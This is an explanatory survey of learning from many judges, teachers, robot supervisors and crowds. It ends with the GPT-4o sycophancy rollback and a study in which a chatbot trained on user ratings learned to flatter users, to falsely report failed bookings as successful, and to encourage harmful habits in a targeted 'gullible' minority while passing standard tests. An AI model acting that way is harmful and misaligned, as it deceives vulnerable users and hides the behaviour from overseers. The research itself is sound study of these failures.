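The similarity measure compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than those independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Across nine AI judges and 39 models, the correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65.

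In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If such a judge provided the rewards, training could push a model towards the judge's own mistakes.

Similarity between teacher and student also matters when an AI teacher supplies the training labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors differed more from its teacher's, probably because the teacher knew more that the student did not. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, so finding a teacher with different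 weaknesses may become harder as models improve.

### Accuracy matters more than variety

Designers often try to solve this by choosing judges from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why that may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

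p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both judges. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The researchers tested 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether it represented a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Kohli's results are similar. In each of his three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's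 effective size to 1.93.

Designers can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give judges pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one judge rejects the true claim in each, which makes that judge's answers consistent, so the check works worst on judges trained to be consistent.

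### Ensembles of reward models

A designer can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and average their scores or lower the reward when they disagree. If the models differ only in their random starting points, averaging reduces errors caused by chance in training, but the models still share any error in the feedback. If annotators rated long answers too highly, every reward model will probably do the same. A penalty for disagreement then doesn't lower the reward for long answers, and the policy learns to write answers that are longer than people want.

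Even reward models from different developers may share training data. The two leading reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested were both trained on parts of HelpSteer2, and neither could distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

Designers also use an ensemble to choose what to ask teachers, on the theory that the reward models disagree most where their predictions are least reliable. Páez Franco tested this with ensembles of three reward models. When the simulated answers did not conflict, asking about the pairs the models disagreed on most trained a better moon lander than asking about random pairs. When many answers conflicted, it did much worse than asking at random, with an average reward of about −30,000 compared with −18,000. These results average only three training runs, but they suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a poor way to choose questions when the teachers'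 answers conflict.

### Several AI teachers for one student

AI teachers can give much more detailed feedback than a choice between two answers. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) at that point. Training raises the student's probability of writing a token if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and lowers it if the teacher's is lower. Because the student wrote the text, it gets feedback on its own mistakes.

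With several specialised teachers, the usual method sends each question to the relevant one, so a medical teacher scores medical answers and a mathematics teacher scores mathematical ones. The teachers never judge the same answer, but they all change the same θ. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that this worked well for mathematics and programming, but not when one of the subjects was medicine. A student averaged 41.0% on medical tests before training, 47.9% after training with the medical teacher alone, and 39.5% after training with both the medical and mathematics teachers.

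Their solution is to have a second teacher score the same text. For each token, let u be the logarithm of the assigned teacher's probability divided by that of a fixed reference model, and let v be the same quantity for the second teacher. Then

s = tanh(u/τ) × tanh(v/τ)

λ = 1 + g·s, kept within fixed limits

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, τ sets how quickly it reaches those limits, and g sets how much agreement matters. If both teachers think the token more likely than the reference model does, or both think it less likely, s is positive. If they pull in opposite directions, s is negative. The training signal for the token is

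λu − ln(student's probability / reference model's probability)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary distillation. Suppose τ = 1 and g = 0.5, and both teachers give a token twice the reference model's probability. Each tanh term is then 0.6, so s = 0.36 and λ = 1.18, which strengthens the assigned teacher's influence by 18%. If the second teacher instead gives the token half the reference model's probability, λ is 0.82.

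The method also compares the two teachers' updates to θ. Where they conflict, it removes as much of the conflicting part of the assigned teacher's update as it can without making the update too small.

With both corrected updates and agreement weights, the student trained on mathematics and medicine scored 48.2% in medicine, compared with 39.5% under the usual method, and 47.6% in mathematics, compared with 46.0%. Without the agreement weights, it scored 47.7% in medicine and 45.8% in mathematics. So correcting the updates produced most of the gain in medicine, while the agreement weights mainly helped mathematics. When all three subjects were combined, the average score was 52.9%, compared with 49.8% under the usual method.

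Tian and colleagues use the second teacher to test whether a correction is compatible with another skill, without assuming that this teacher knows the right answer. A mathematics teacher's objection can therefore weaken a correct medical lesson. The method also strengthens any preference the teachers share, even a mistaken one. All the teachers and students were versions of Qwen3 models, so the method could strengthen a mistake the teachers had all inherited.

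## Robot fleets supervised by several people

Amazon, Waymo, Zoox and other companies have remote staff who take over when robots get stuck. Each person can steer only one robot at a time, so if ten people look after a hundred robots, the company has to decide which robots get help. That decision also affects what the robots learn, because their shared policy trains on the situations that people handle. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem as *interactive fleet learning*.

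### The interactive fleet learning model

M people supervise a fleet of N robots. At each time step:

1. An assignment rule, written ω, determines who helps whom. Its inputs are every robot's situation, the current policy and any help already under way.
2. Each assigned person steers a robot or, if the robot can't continue, resets it by hand. A delivery robot that has tipped over would need a reset.
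3. All the other robots follow the shared policy.
4. The system adds people's steering actions, and the situations in which they took them, to one pooled dataset. It then updates θ using everything collected so far.

The assignment rule produces a table with a row for each robot and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if that person is helping that robot and 0 otherwise. No row or column can contain more than one 1, so two people never correct the same robot at once. The pooled dataset records people's actions without identifying who took them.

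Hoque and colleagues look for the assignment rule with the highest *return on human effort*, averaged over the ways a run could turn out:

return on human effort = (M/N) × (Σₜ Σᵢ rᵢₜ) / (1 + Σₜ hₜ)

Here rᵢₜ is robot i's reward at time t, and hₜ is the number of people helping at time t. The numerator is the fleet's total reward, and the denominator is the total time people spent helping, plus 1 to avoid dividing by zero if nobody helps. The factor M/N converts these totals into reward per robot and helping time per person, so that fleets of different sizes can be compared.

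Suppose 100 robots complete 5,000 deliveries while their ten supervisors spend a total of 999 minutes helping. The return is (10/100) × 5,000/(1 + 999) = 0.5. If the robots complete the same deliveries with 499 minutes of help under a better assignment rule, the return doubles to 1.

This measure counts only the time people spend helping, not the time they spend waiting to help. It can also be high when the fleet does badly. In one simulation, a rule based only on uncertainty had the highest return early on although its robots completed very few tasks, apparently because they had requested almost no help.

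### Which robot gets help first

Fleet-DAgger is a family of rules for assigning people to robots. Each rule gives every robot a priority score. A person stays with a robot for a minimum time, and then for as long as the robot remains a high priority. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if people are available.

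The researchers' own version, C.U.R., ranks robots by constraint violation, then uncertainty, then risk:

1. Robots that have violated a constraint come first, because they can do nothing until someone resets them.
2. Next come robots whose policy is uncertain. The system trains several versions of the policy on different subsets of the data and measures how much their chosen actions vary. Where they vary a lot, the data probably contain few examples to copy.
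3. Robots at risk come last. A separate network, trained on earlier failures, estimates the probability that a robot will soon need a reset.

If a robot's uncertainty or risk is below a set threshold, it counts as zero. The order also changes at the start of training, when stuck robots get zero priority. The early policy is so poor that a freed robot would soon get stuck again, so people's time is better spent steering.

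Suppose two people supervise four delivery robots. Robot 1 has tipped over, robot 2 is uncertain about some roadworks, robot 3 is drifting toward a kerb and robot 4 is fine. Normally, one person resets robot 1 and the other steers robot 2. Early in training, the two people instead steer robots 2 and 3, leaving robot 1 on its side.

### A hundred simulated robots and four real arms

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors on three tasks: making a humanoid walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and manipulating a cube with a robot hand. The supervisors were all copies of a program already trained for the task. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives, which included assigning people at random and using people only for resets. Its robots also completed the most tasks during training in all three cases.

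The advantage was less consistent once training ended. The researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with people only resetting stuck robots. On the humanoid task, the C.U.R. policy succeeded 771 times, compared with 746 for the policy trained with random assignment. The gap was larger for the four-legged robot, at 257 to 207. With the robot hand, the policy trained with random assignment did better, with 7,360 successes to 6,033. The rule that gets the most work out of a fleet during training therefore doesn't always produce the best shared policy.

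More supervisors helped only up to a point. On the two walking tasks, 25 people achieved about as much as 50, and ten gave the highest return on human effort. Robots failed faster than one person could reset them, so a single supervisor had to spend all their time on resets.

The researchers then tested the method on four real robot arms at two sites half a mile apart. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target. Two members of the research team steered the arms over the internet by choosing one of four pushes. C.U.R. did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy look uncertain where it doesn't need help.

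### Sending people to different problems

Ranking robots one at a time can also waste effort. Suppose two people are available to help four robots. Three robots are stuck at the same kind of kerb, each with an uncertainty of 0.9, and the fourth is unsure how to cross a tram line, with an uncertainty of 0.7. A simple ranking assigns both people to robots at kerbs, where they teach nearly the same lesson twice.

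*Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *submodular* measure of value, under which each addition to a set is worth less the more the set already contains. Once one person has gone to the kerb, a second would add little there, so the second goes to the tram line. The method also allows for unreliable connections, whereas Hoque and colleagues assumed that commands arrive without delay. In simulations with 100 robots, the method raised return on human effort by a factor of up to 3.37. The researchers also tested it with remote steering over a real 5G network.

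### When supervisors act differently

Hoque and colleagues assume that all supervisors would do the same thing in the same situation. It then makes no difference who helps a robot, so their rule ranks the robots and sends whichever supervisor is free.

Real operators have different habits. If one passes obstacles on the left and another on the right, the policy may average their commands, as in the steering example. The uncertainty score also becomes misleading, because one version of the policy may learn to go left and another right, so the variation between them is large even though both routes are safe. The system then sends people to a robot that doesn't need them, and their conflicting commands go into the pooled dataset.

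Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, short for implicit interactive fleet learning, tried to solve both problems. Their policy doesn't output an action directly. A network assigns an *energy* E(o, a) to each possible action a after observation o, and training makes the energy low for actions that people took in similar situations. The robot then searches for an action with low energy. The probability of an action is

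π(a | o) = exp(−E(o, a)) / Z(o)

where Z(o) is the total of exp(−E) over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Going left and going right can both have low energy while driving straight at the obstacle has high energy.

To train the network, the computer generates several alternatives to each action a person took. It then adjusts θ to make the person's action more probable than the alternatives. If there is only one alternative, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from preference learning, with −E in place of the reward.

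### Measuring uncertainty with two energy functions

To measure uncertainty, Datta and colleagues train two energy functions on different samples of the data and compare the probabilities they give to actions. They use the *Jeffreys divergence*, which adds up how far the first distribution is from the second and how far the second is from the first:

D = (average of E₂ − E₁ over actions drawn from π₁) + (average of E₁ − E₂ over actions drawn from π₂)

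Each direction alone would also involve the two Z totals, which are very slow to compute. They appear with opposite signs in the two directions, so they cancel, which is why the researchers chose this measure over better-known ones.

Suppose a robot can go only left or right. If both functions give each route an energy of 0, D is 0, even if one function happens to select left and the other right. If the first gives left 0 and right 2 while the second gives left 2 and right 0, each selects its lower-energy route 88% of the time and D is about 3.05. Adding 10 to all of the second function's energies leaves D unchanged, because it adds 10 to the first average and subtracts 10 from the second.

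This reduces false alarms as long as each sample of the data includes both routes. If one sample contains only left turns and the other only right turns, D will still be high. The assignment rule sends people to the most uncertain robots first and then to those that need resetting.

### The fork and the cube

The first test was a simulated maze in which a robot could go above or below a large block and then had to follow a long corridor. A scripted supervisor gave 100 demonstrations, choosing the upper or lower path at random. The researchers then added wind, which had been absent from the demonstrations, to push the robot upward in part of the corridor.

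Ordinary imitation failed in all 100 trials because it averaged the two paths and got stuck at the fork. An energy function trained only on the demonstrations got past the fork but also failed every trial, because it couldn't recover once the wind had pushed the robot to the top of the corridor. Implicit interactive fleet learning, which added corrections during training, succeeded in every trial without help at test time.

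This shows that a policy may need both corrections in new situations and a way to represent several good actions. But the variety came from one scripted supervisor acting at random. Datta and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to the policy, since data from several people with different habits would look the same. That is true of the fork, but real operators may also differ in skill.

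A second test used supervisors who did differ. In a simulation of 100 robot arms stacking one cube on another, ten scripted supervisors formed four groups, and each group grasped the cube by a different face. The researchers later repeated the test with two ways of grasping. The table gives the average number of cubes stacked across three runs.

| Method | Successes with four ways of grasping | Successes with two ways of grasping |
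|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation, no steering | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Energy function, no steering | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary policy, help where uncertain | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Energy function, random help | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Energy function, help where uncertain | 26.7 | 17.7 |

In this test the robot policy was frozen while the supervisors intervened, so the robots learned nothing from their interventions. The result, 26.7 successes against 7.0, is therefore little evidence of how well a shared policy learns from people who disagree. Datta and colleagues take it as evidence that energy functions suit supervisors who differ, but much of the gain must have come from sending help to the right robots at the right moments. The energy function did no better than ordinary imitation without steering, and robots using it stacked nothing when help went to random robots.

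The physical test is better evidence on that point, because the policy was retrained twice while people were correcting it. Two people supervised four robot arms that had to push a cube around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always chose the clockwise route and the other the anticlockwise one.

Over three trials, implicit interactive fleet learning averaged 36.3 successes, compared with 7.0 for the ordinary interactive method and 20.3 for an energy function without steering. Its return on human effort was 0.71, against 0.13 for the ordinary interactive method. Some of the successes may have come while a person was steering, since the count covers the whole trial. The arms needed about as many resets (37.0) as with the energy function alone (35.3), so the corrections did not teach them to avoid collisions. The two people were again members of the research team,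 and a rule fixed in advance determined how they differed.

Energy functions are also slower than an ordinary policy. Choosing actions took 82 times as long, and estimating uncertainty took 340 times as long, although the uncertainty estimates still took just under a second for 100 simulated robots.

### From energy functions to diffusion and flow

Datta and colleagues proposed trying *diffusion policies* in fleets next. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and removes the noise in small steps until an action remains. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so one policy can learn to go either left or right. Related *flow-based* policies learn which direction to move the numbers at each step.

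*Learning from Fleet Experience* and Wang and colleagues both trained flow-based policies that took camera images and a written instruction as input. In principle, such policies avoid the averaging problem. But the main experiments in both reports don't compare them with policies that average, so the results don't show how much the flow-based design helps when operators disagree.

Unlike the Fleet-DAgger rules, these systems also rely on operators to notice when a robot needs correcting. This avoids false alarms from an uncertainty score, but people have to keep watching the robots.

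### Corrections from many operators

*SOP* (2026) describes ten two-armed robots that learned to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes with one shared policy. Operators took over when a robot was failing, and the system sent updated parameters to the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, success rates on the three kinds of task were between 94% and 98%. Training gave each task equal weight so that a task with more recordings could not dominate, but it had no similar rule to limit the influence of one operator's corrections.

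These corrections improved the policy much more than extra demonstrations did. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a weaker policy's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of corrected practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours amount to at most 12 robot-hours, even if four robots practised at once.

More robots also made learning faster. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success on the grocery tasks, two took 126.5 and four took 71.7. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* describes the speedup as nearly linear. The four robots used about 287 minutes of robot time in total, 65% more than the single robot.

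*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows what can go wrong with too few robots and operators. In the initial teaching phase, operators' takeovers raised average success across five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. The researchers also varied the number of robots, with these results on the three hardest tasks:

| Task | Before corrections | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
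| Phone charging | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | not tested |
| Stool assembly | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Corrections on a single robot made the policy almost useless at assembling stools. The researchers suggest that it may have learned the quirks of one robot and one operator, which did not carry over to the two robots used for testing. They also suggest that gains levelled off in larger fleets because people couldn't watch and correct so many robots. The experiment can't separate these causes, because larger fleets also collected more data.

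Skill varied widely between operators and between tasks. Six operators each tried every task 20 times by remote control. On phone packaging, the best two each succeeded 19 times and the worst 5 times. But the worst packer succeeded in all 20 attempts at arranging flowers, while one of the best packers succeeded only 12 times at flowers and 12 times at phone charging. A single reliability score per operator would therefore be misleading, as it was for the night-shift operator whose skill depended on the light.

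The training method filtered operators' corrections without identifying who made them. It kept only successful attempts and skipped the start of each takeover, when people often hesitate or move abruptly. It also ignored the examples in each batch that the current policy fitted worst, to limit the effect of an unusual 5–10% of the data. The researchers acknowledge that a poor fit doesn't prove the person was wrong. If one operator has an unusual but effective way of packing a box, this filter could remove many examples of it.

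### Judging results instead of copying people

Another way to handle differences between operators is to rely less on their actions. After the initial corrections, the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* copied only their own successful attempts. When a robot failed, the system searched for successful attempts that had passed through similar situations and trained on those more often. This raised the average success rate from 81.0% to 97.3%, which was 16.7 percentage points above the operators' average when they controlled the robots remotely. Detailed criteria for judging success in each task left the operators less room to disagree.

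This approach also needed a large fleet. Training with eight robots lowered the success rate on phone packaging from 79.2% to 70.8%, while training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. A small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to cover the ways its robots fail.

Wang and colleagues kept human takeovers, but their method estimates how likely each action is to lead to success, whether a person or the policy chose it. Over eight tasks it scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for a method that imitates corrections. On the four longest tasks, the scores were 0.91 and 0.73. Imitating corrections reduced the score for making tea from 0.64 to 0.60.

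Wang and colleagues think inconsistent human corrections are a likely reason. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because their method also learned from failed attempts, which the imitation method could not use. A direct test would give both methods the same amount of data, once from operators who all use one technique and once from operators who use different ones.

### Robots that do not affect one another

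In Hoque and colleagues' model, robots influence one another only through the policy they share and by competing for people's attention. One robot's actions never change another robot's situation, and the fleet's reward is the sum of the robots' rewards, so nobody has to work out how much each robot contributed to a joint result.

Such experiments cannot identify corrections that work for one robot but fail when every robot follows them. Suppose an operator sees a delivery robot waiting in a crowded street and steers it into an empty alley. Robots in different towns can all use this correction, but if a hundred robots work in the same district, the next update may send them all into the alley and block it.

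## Training on feedback from the public

The supervisors of a robot fleet are usually employees whom a company has chosen and trained. Members of the public are far more numerous and often help for free, but nobody has selected them. Some misunderstand the task, and a few may deliberately give false feedback. Cobot learned from the regulars of one online community, while later projects recruited strangers.

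### Strangers teaching simulated robots

In 2015 Anetsberger and Bongard, two researchers at the University of Vermont, streamed a simulated robot on Twitch, a live-video site, and let anyone watching give it orders (*Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*, 2016). Every three minutes, the command that viewers had typed most often took effect. The robot then tried six random ways of moving for 30 seconds each, and viewers typed whether each one obeyed the command. Over 22 days, 424 people entered 8,943 commands, the most popular being "jump". They also entered 7,503 judgements, of which only 28% were positive.

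The researchers then replayed the movements made under "jump" with touch sensors added to the robot, and trained a small neural network to predict the viewers' verdicts from the sensor readings. About 78% of the movements had received only "no", so a network could have looked accurate by always predicting "no". To prevent this, the researchers gave the remaining movements as much total weight as the unanimous failures. The network predicted real verdicts on movements it had not seen better than it predicted shuffled ones, so the viewers' judgements contained usable information. Viewers tended to approve of robots that spent less time touching the ground, which makes sense for jumping. But the robots never learned to jump, because their movements stayed random.

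A robot with such a network could predict people's reactions to a movement before making it. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) defines a safe robot as one that predicts these reactions accurately, although it notes that a robot could predict disapproval and go ahead anyway. The researchers streamed robots with ten kinds of body to 550 participants over 31 days. For each of the eight kinds with enough data, they trained a separate network to predict judgements of "move" and "stop". Seven of the eight networks did better on real judgements than on shuffled ones. Errors were lowest for the table-shaped and starfish-shaped robots, possibly because viewers found it easier to agree about these bodies, but the researchers did not test this.

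Mahoor and colleagues also bred new robots from the ones viewers liked and judged obedient. The robots did not obey more commands over time. A robot that had adapted to one command could easily drop out of the population when viewers chose another. The software also represented each command by a single random number, so the numbers did not show that "run" was closer in meaning to "walk" than to "stop".

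In *Crowd grounding*, Matthews and Bongard (2020) instead gave the robots word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Their stream ran for more than nine months, and 1,058 people typed something into it. Viewers now saw two robots at once and chose the more obedient one. Robots from lines that had survived longer received slightly better ratings (correlation 0.13).

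The researchers also asked whether robots that did well at one command did well at similar ones. Across all pairs of commands, similarity in meaning was unrelated to similarity in the crowd's verdicts. When they excluded commands with few judgements, they found a correlation of up to 0.25. Popular commands may have produced more consistent robots, or the data on rarely judged commands may have been too noisy to show a pattern. Only one of the six largest families of related robots showed the pattern on its own.

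### Noise and hostile viewers

Some errors came from a delay in what viewers saw. They saw a robot 10 to 20 seconds late, when the computer might already be simulating another one. Anetsberger and Bongard therefore changed the robot's colour with each new way of moving, and viewers typed the colour along with their verdict. The system counted only verdicts on the current and previous colours.

To guard against hostile viewers, the Vermont experiments relied mainly on Twitch's filter for banned words and on the hope that honest viewers would outnumber hostile ones. Movements often received too few judgements for that to work. In the first experiment, the movements that anyone judged received 1.18 judgements on average, so at least four in five of them had only one. If that one was a hostile "no", it was the only feedback the movement received. In the last experiment, one person gave 3,963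 judgements, while the median user gave six. Matthews and Bongard acknowledge that differences in users' honesty may have affected their results.

The incentives did not favour accuracy either. Mahoor and colleagues awarded a point for every command or judgement and displayed the top five scorers, so viewers could move up the ranking whether or not their input was accurate.

### Letting the crowd guide exploration

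Bad feedback does less damage if it affects only what a robot tries, and not what it counts as success. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, built a method called Human Guided Exploration on this principle. The designer specifies a goal, such as a particular arrangement of objects in a kitchen, and the method repeats four steps:

1. People see two situations the robot has already reached and choose the one closer to the goal.
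2. The system fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices, which gives each situation s an estimated distance f(s) from the goal.
3. The robot returns to an earlier situation, chosen with probability proportional to exp(−αf(s)), and explores at random from there.
4. The system treats wherever the robot ended up as if it had been the goal all along. The robot's actions then become a correct demonstration of how to reach that place, and the policy learns to copy them.

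Human feedback affects only the choice of starting point in step 3. Suppose the robot has reached two situations, and the crowd's answers give them distances of 1 and 3. With α = 1, the robot explores from the first 88% of the time and from the second 12%. If the crowd has ranked them in the wrong order, the robot still starts from the better one about one time in eight, so it learns more slowly but does not learn the wrong task. With α = 5, it would start from the better one only about once in 22,000 attempts. The designer therefore has to keep α low enough that the robot can still learn when the crowd is wrong.

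For the main test, 109 people in 13 countries compared situations in a simulated kitchen. The researchers suggested that each person make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average. The policy learned better from these 2,678 comparisons than from computer-generated ones or from 1,670 comparisons made by just four people. Torne and colleagues infer that a more varied crowd did no harm, though the larger crowd also supplied 60% more data. In separate tests with simulated noise, the robot took longer but still learned the task.

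MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* reports that the researchers hoped to teach several agents at once. The method seems well suited to a shared policy, since robots could explore from different starting points and learn from one another's routes. But the designer must be able to specify the goal in advance, so the method can't be used to decide whether a delivery robot should take a busy street or a quiet one. It also gives people no way to object to how a robot reached its goal. And a hostile crowd could send a real robot somewhere it might break something while exploring.

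### Checking every contribution

CrowdMAPS trains robots directly on actions that the crowd suggests, which is riskier, so a researcher checked each suggestion. The share rejected ranged from 2% for inserting a peg to 49% for putting a cube in a drawer. Song and colleagues gave each action the robot had performed four times the weight of a crowd suggestion, but there were nine suggestions for each performed action, so the crowd still supplied 69% of the weight.

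The content of the suggestions mattered as well as their number. When the researchers replaced them with random variations on the performed action, average success fell from 74.2% to 43.3%. In a second test, the researchers started with policies that had been trained on expert demonstrations and averaged 26 out of 100 across five tasks. Adding more expert demonstrations raised the average to 53, while adding the crowd's suggestions instead raised it to 73. The two kinds of extra data used about the same amount of robot time, but reaching the same performance took about 1.5 times as much human time with the crowd as with experts.

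These 47 participants did not represent the public well, since 43 were students and none was older than 34. Song and colleagues suggest that some of the checking could rely on experienced contributors, agreement among annotators or a trained model. A company that trains a chatbot on millions of ratings would need a method like these, because no researcher could read every rating.

### The GPT-4o update

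OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The weights on these signals determine which answers score highest. OpenAI believes that adding users' ratings as a signal in the April 2025 update, together with the update's other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A simple calculation shows how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

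0.6(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.6 − w

The honest answer has the higher total score as long as ratings have less than 60% of the weight. Just above 60%, a policy that maximises the total switches entirely to flattery, even though neither the users nor the primary signal has changed. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also compared the new version with the old one in a test with a small number of users, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called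 this the wrong decision.

The day before it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI gave the model new standing instructions to reduce the flattery. Restoring the old version then took about 24 hours. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when its metrics looked good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight users' long-term satisfaction more heavily. It also promises a choice of default personalities, because one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

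Sycophancy may begin before a model is trained on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced it through every saved stage of training in models whose developers had published the whole process. It appeared mainly during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and during fine-tuning on example answers, both of which come before training on people's preferences. This suggests shifting some of the blame from users' tastes to developers' choice of data. But GPT-4o was not one of the models studied, and ratings can still amplify an existing tendency.

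### Learning whom to manipulate

The flattery in GPT-4o was widespread enough that OpenAI noticed it within days. A fault that affected only a few users could last much longer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a fault.

The researchers started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the chatbot on them, and collected new conversations.

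In the four kinds of conversation, users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice on whether to try something risky, agreement with their politics, or help booking a ticket or a table. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see that. At first every simulated user gave higher ratings for harmful behaviour of some kind. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging a recovering heroin user to take "a small hit" before an important evening at work, and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded.

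The researchers then made the test more realistic by having most users in the therapy-style conversations reward good advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. Notes about each user, like those a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations, described members of this minority as gullible and everyone else as independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated the minority about as badly as when the group was larger.

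In one example, a restaurant worker named Mateo asked for help with his anger at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

The chatbot learned which users to target even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In further tests, half of the users rewarded harmful replies. In one, the only other difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and 20% of conversations with the other users.

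### Why averages hide the fault

The ratings of the other 98% do not outweigh the minority's, because they concern different situations. The chatbot's observation o includes the notes about each user, so its behaviour with gullible users depends mostly on gullible users' ratings. A flexible shared policy can learn to mislead one kind of person without changing how it treats others, just as it can learn to turn right at one wall without changing what it does elsewhere.

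Voting rules offer little protection here because each user rates only their own conversation, and the median of a single rating is that rating. Weighting users by how often they agree with others is also difficult when no two of them judge the same reply. The risk probably depends on how many conversations with such users the policy can learn from, not on how small a share they make up, and a popular chatbot has a great many conversations.

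The company's averages may even improve. Suppose 98% of users give an average rating of 7 before and after training, while the other 2% raise theirs from 4 to 9 because the chatbot now encourages their worst ideas. The overall average rises from 6.94 to 7.04. Someone who reads 100 random conversations should expect to find two bad ones but has a 13% chance of finding none.

Standard tests also missed the problem. Higher scores in the table are worse. The first two tests measure how much a user's stated opinion sways the chatbot's answers and its comments on a piece of work.

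| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy conversations, all users reward harm | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy conversations, 2% reward harm | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy conversations with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original, but the tests contained none of the cues that trigger its harmful replies.

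Every copy of a chatbot runs the same θ, so every copy has the fault. It affects people who have never rated anything if something in their messages or notes resembles those of the users who rewarded harm. Presumably a sensible person who happened to like red would have received the same bad advice. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had been susceptible to this kind of manipulation, that would have been 10 million people. A shared policy also makes repairs fast, as OpenAI's one-day rollback showed, but only after somebody has noticed the fault.

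### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried adding examples of safe behaviour to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, as the last row of the table shows, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

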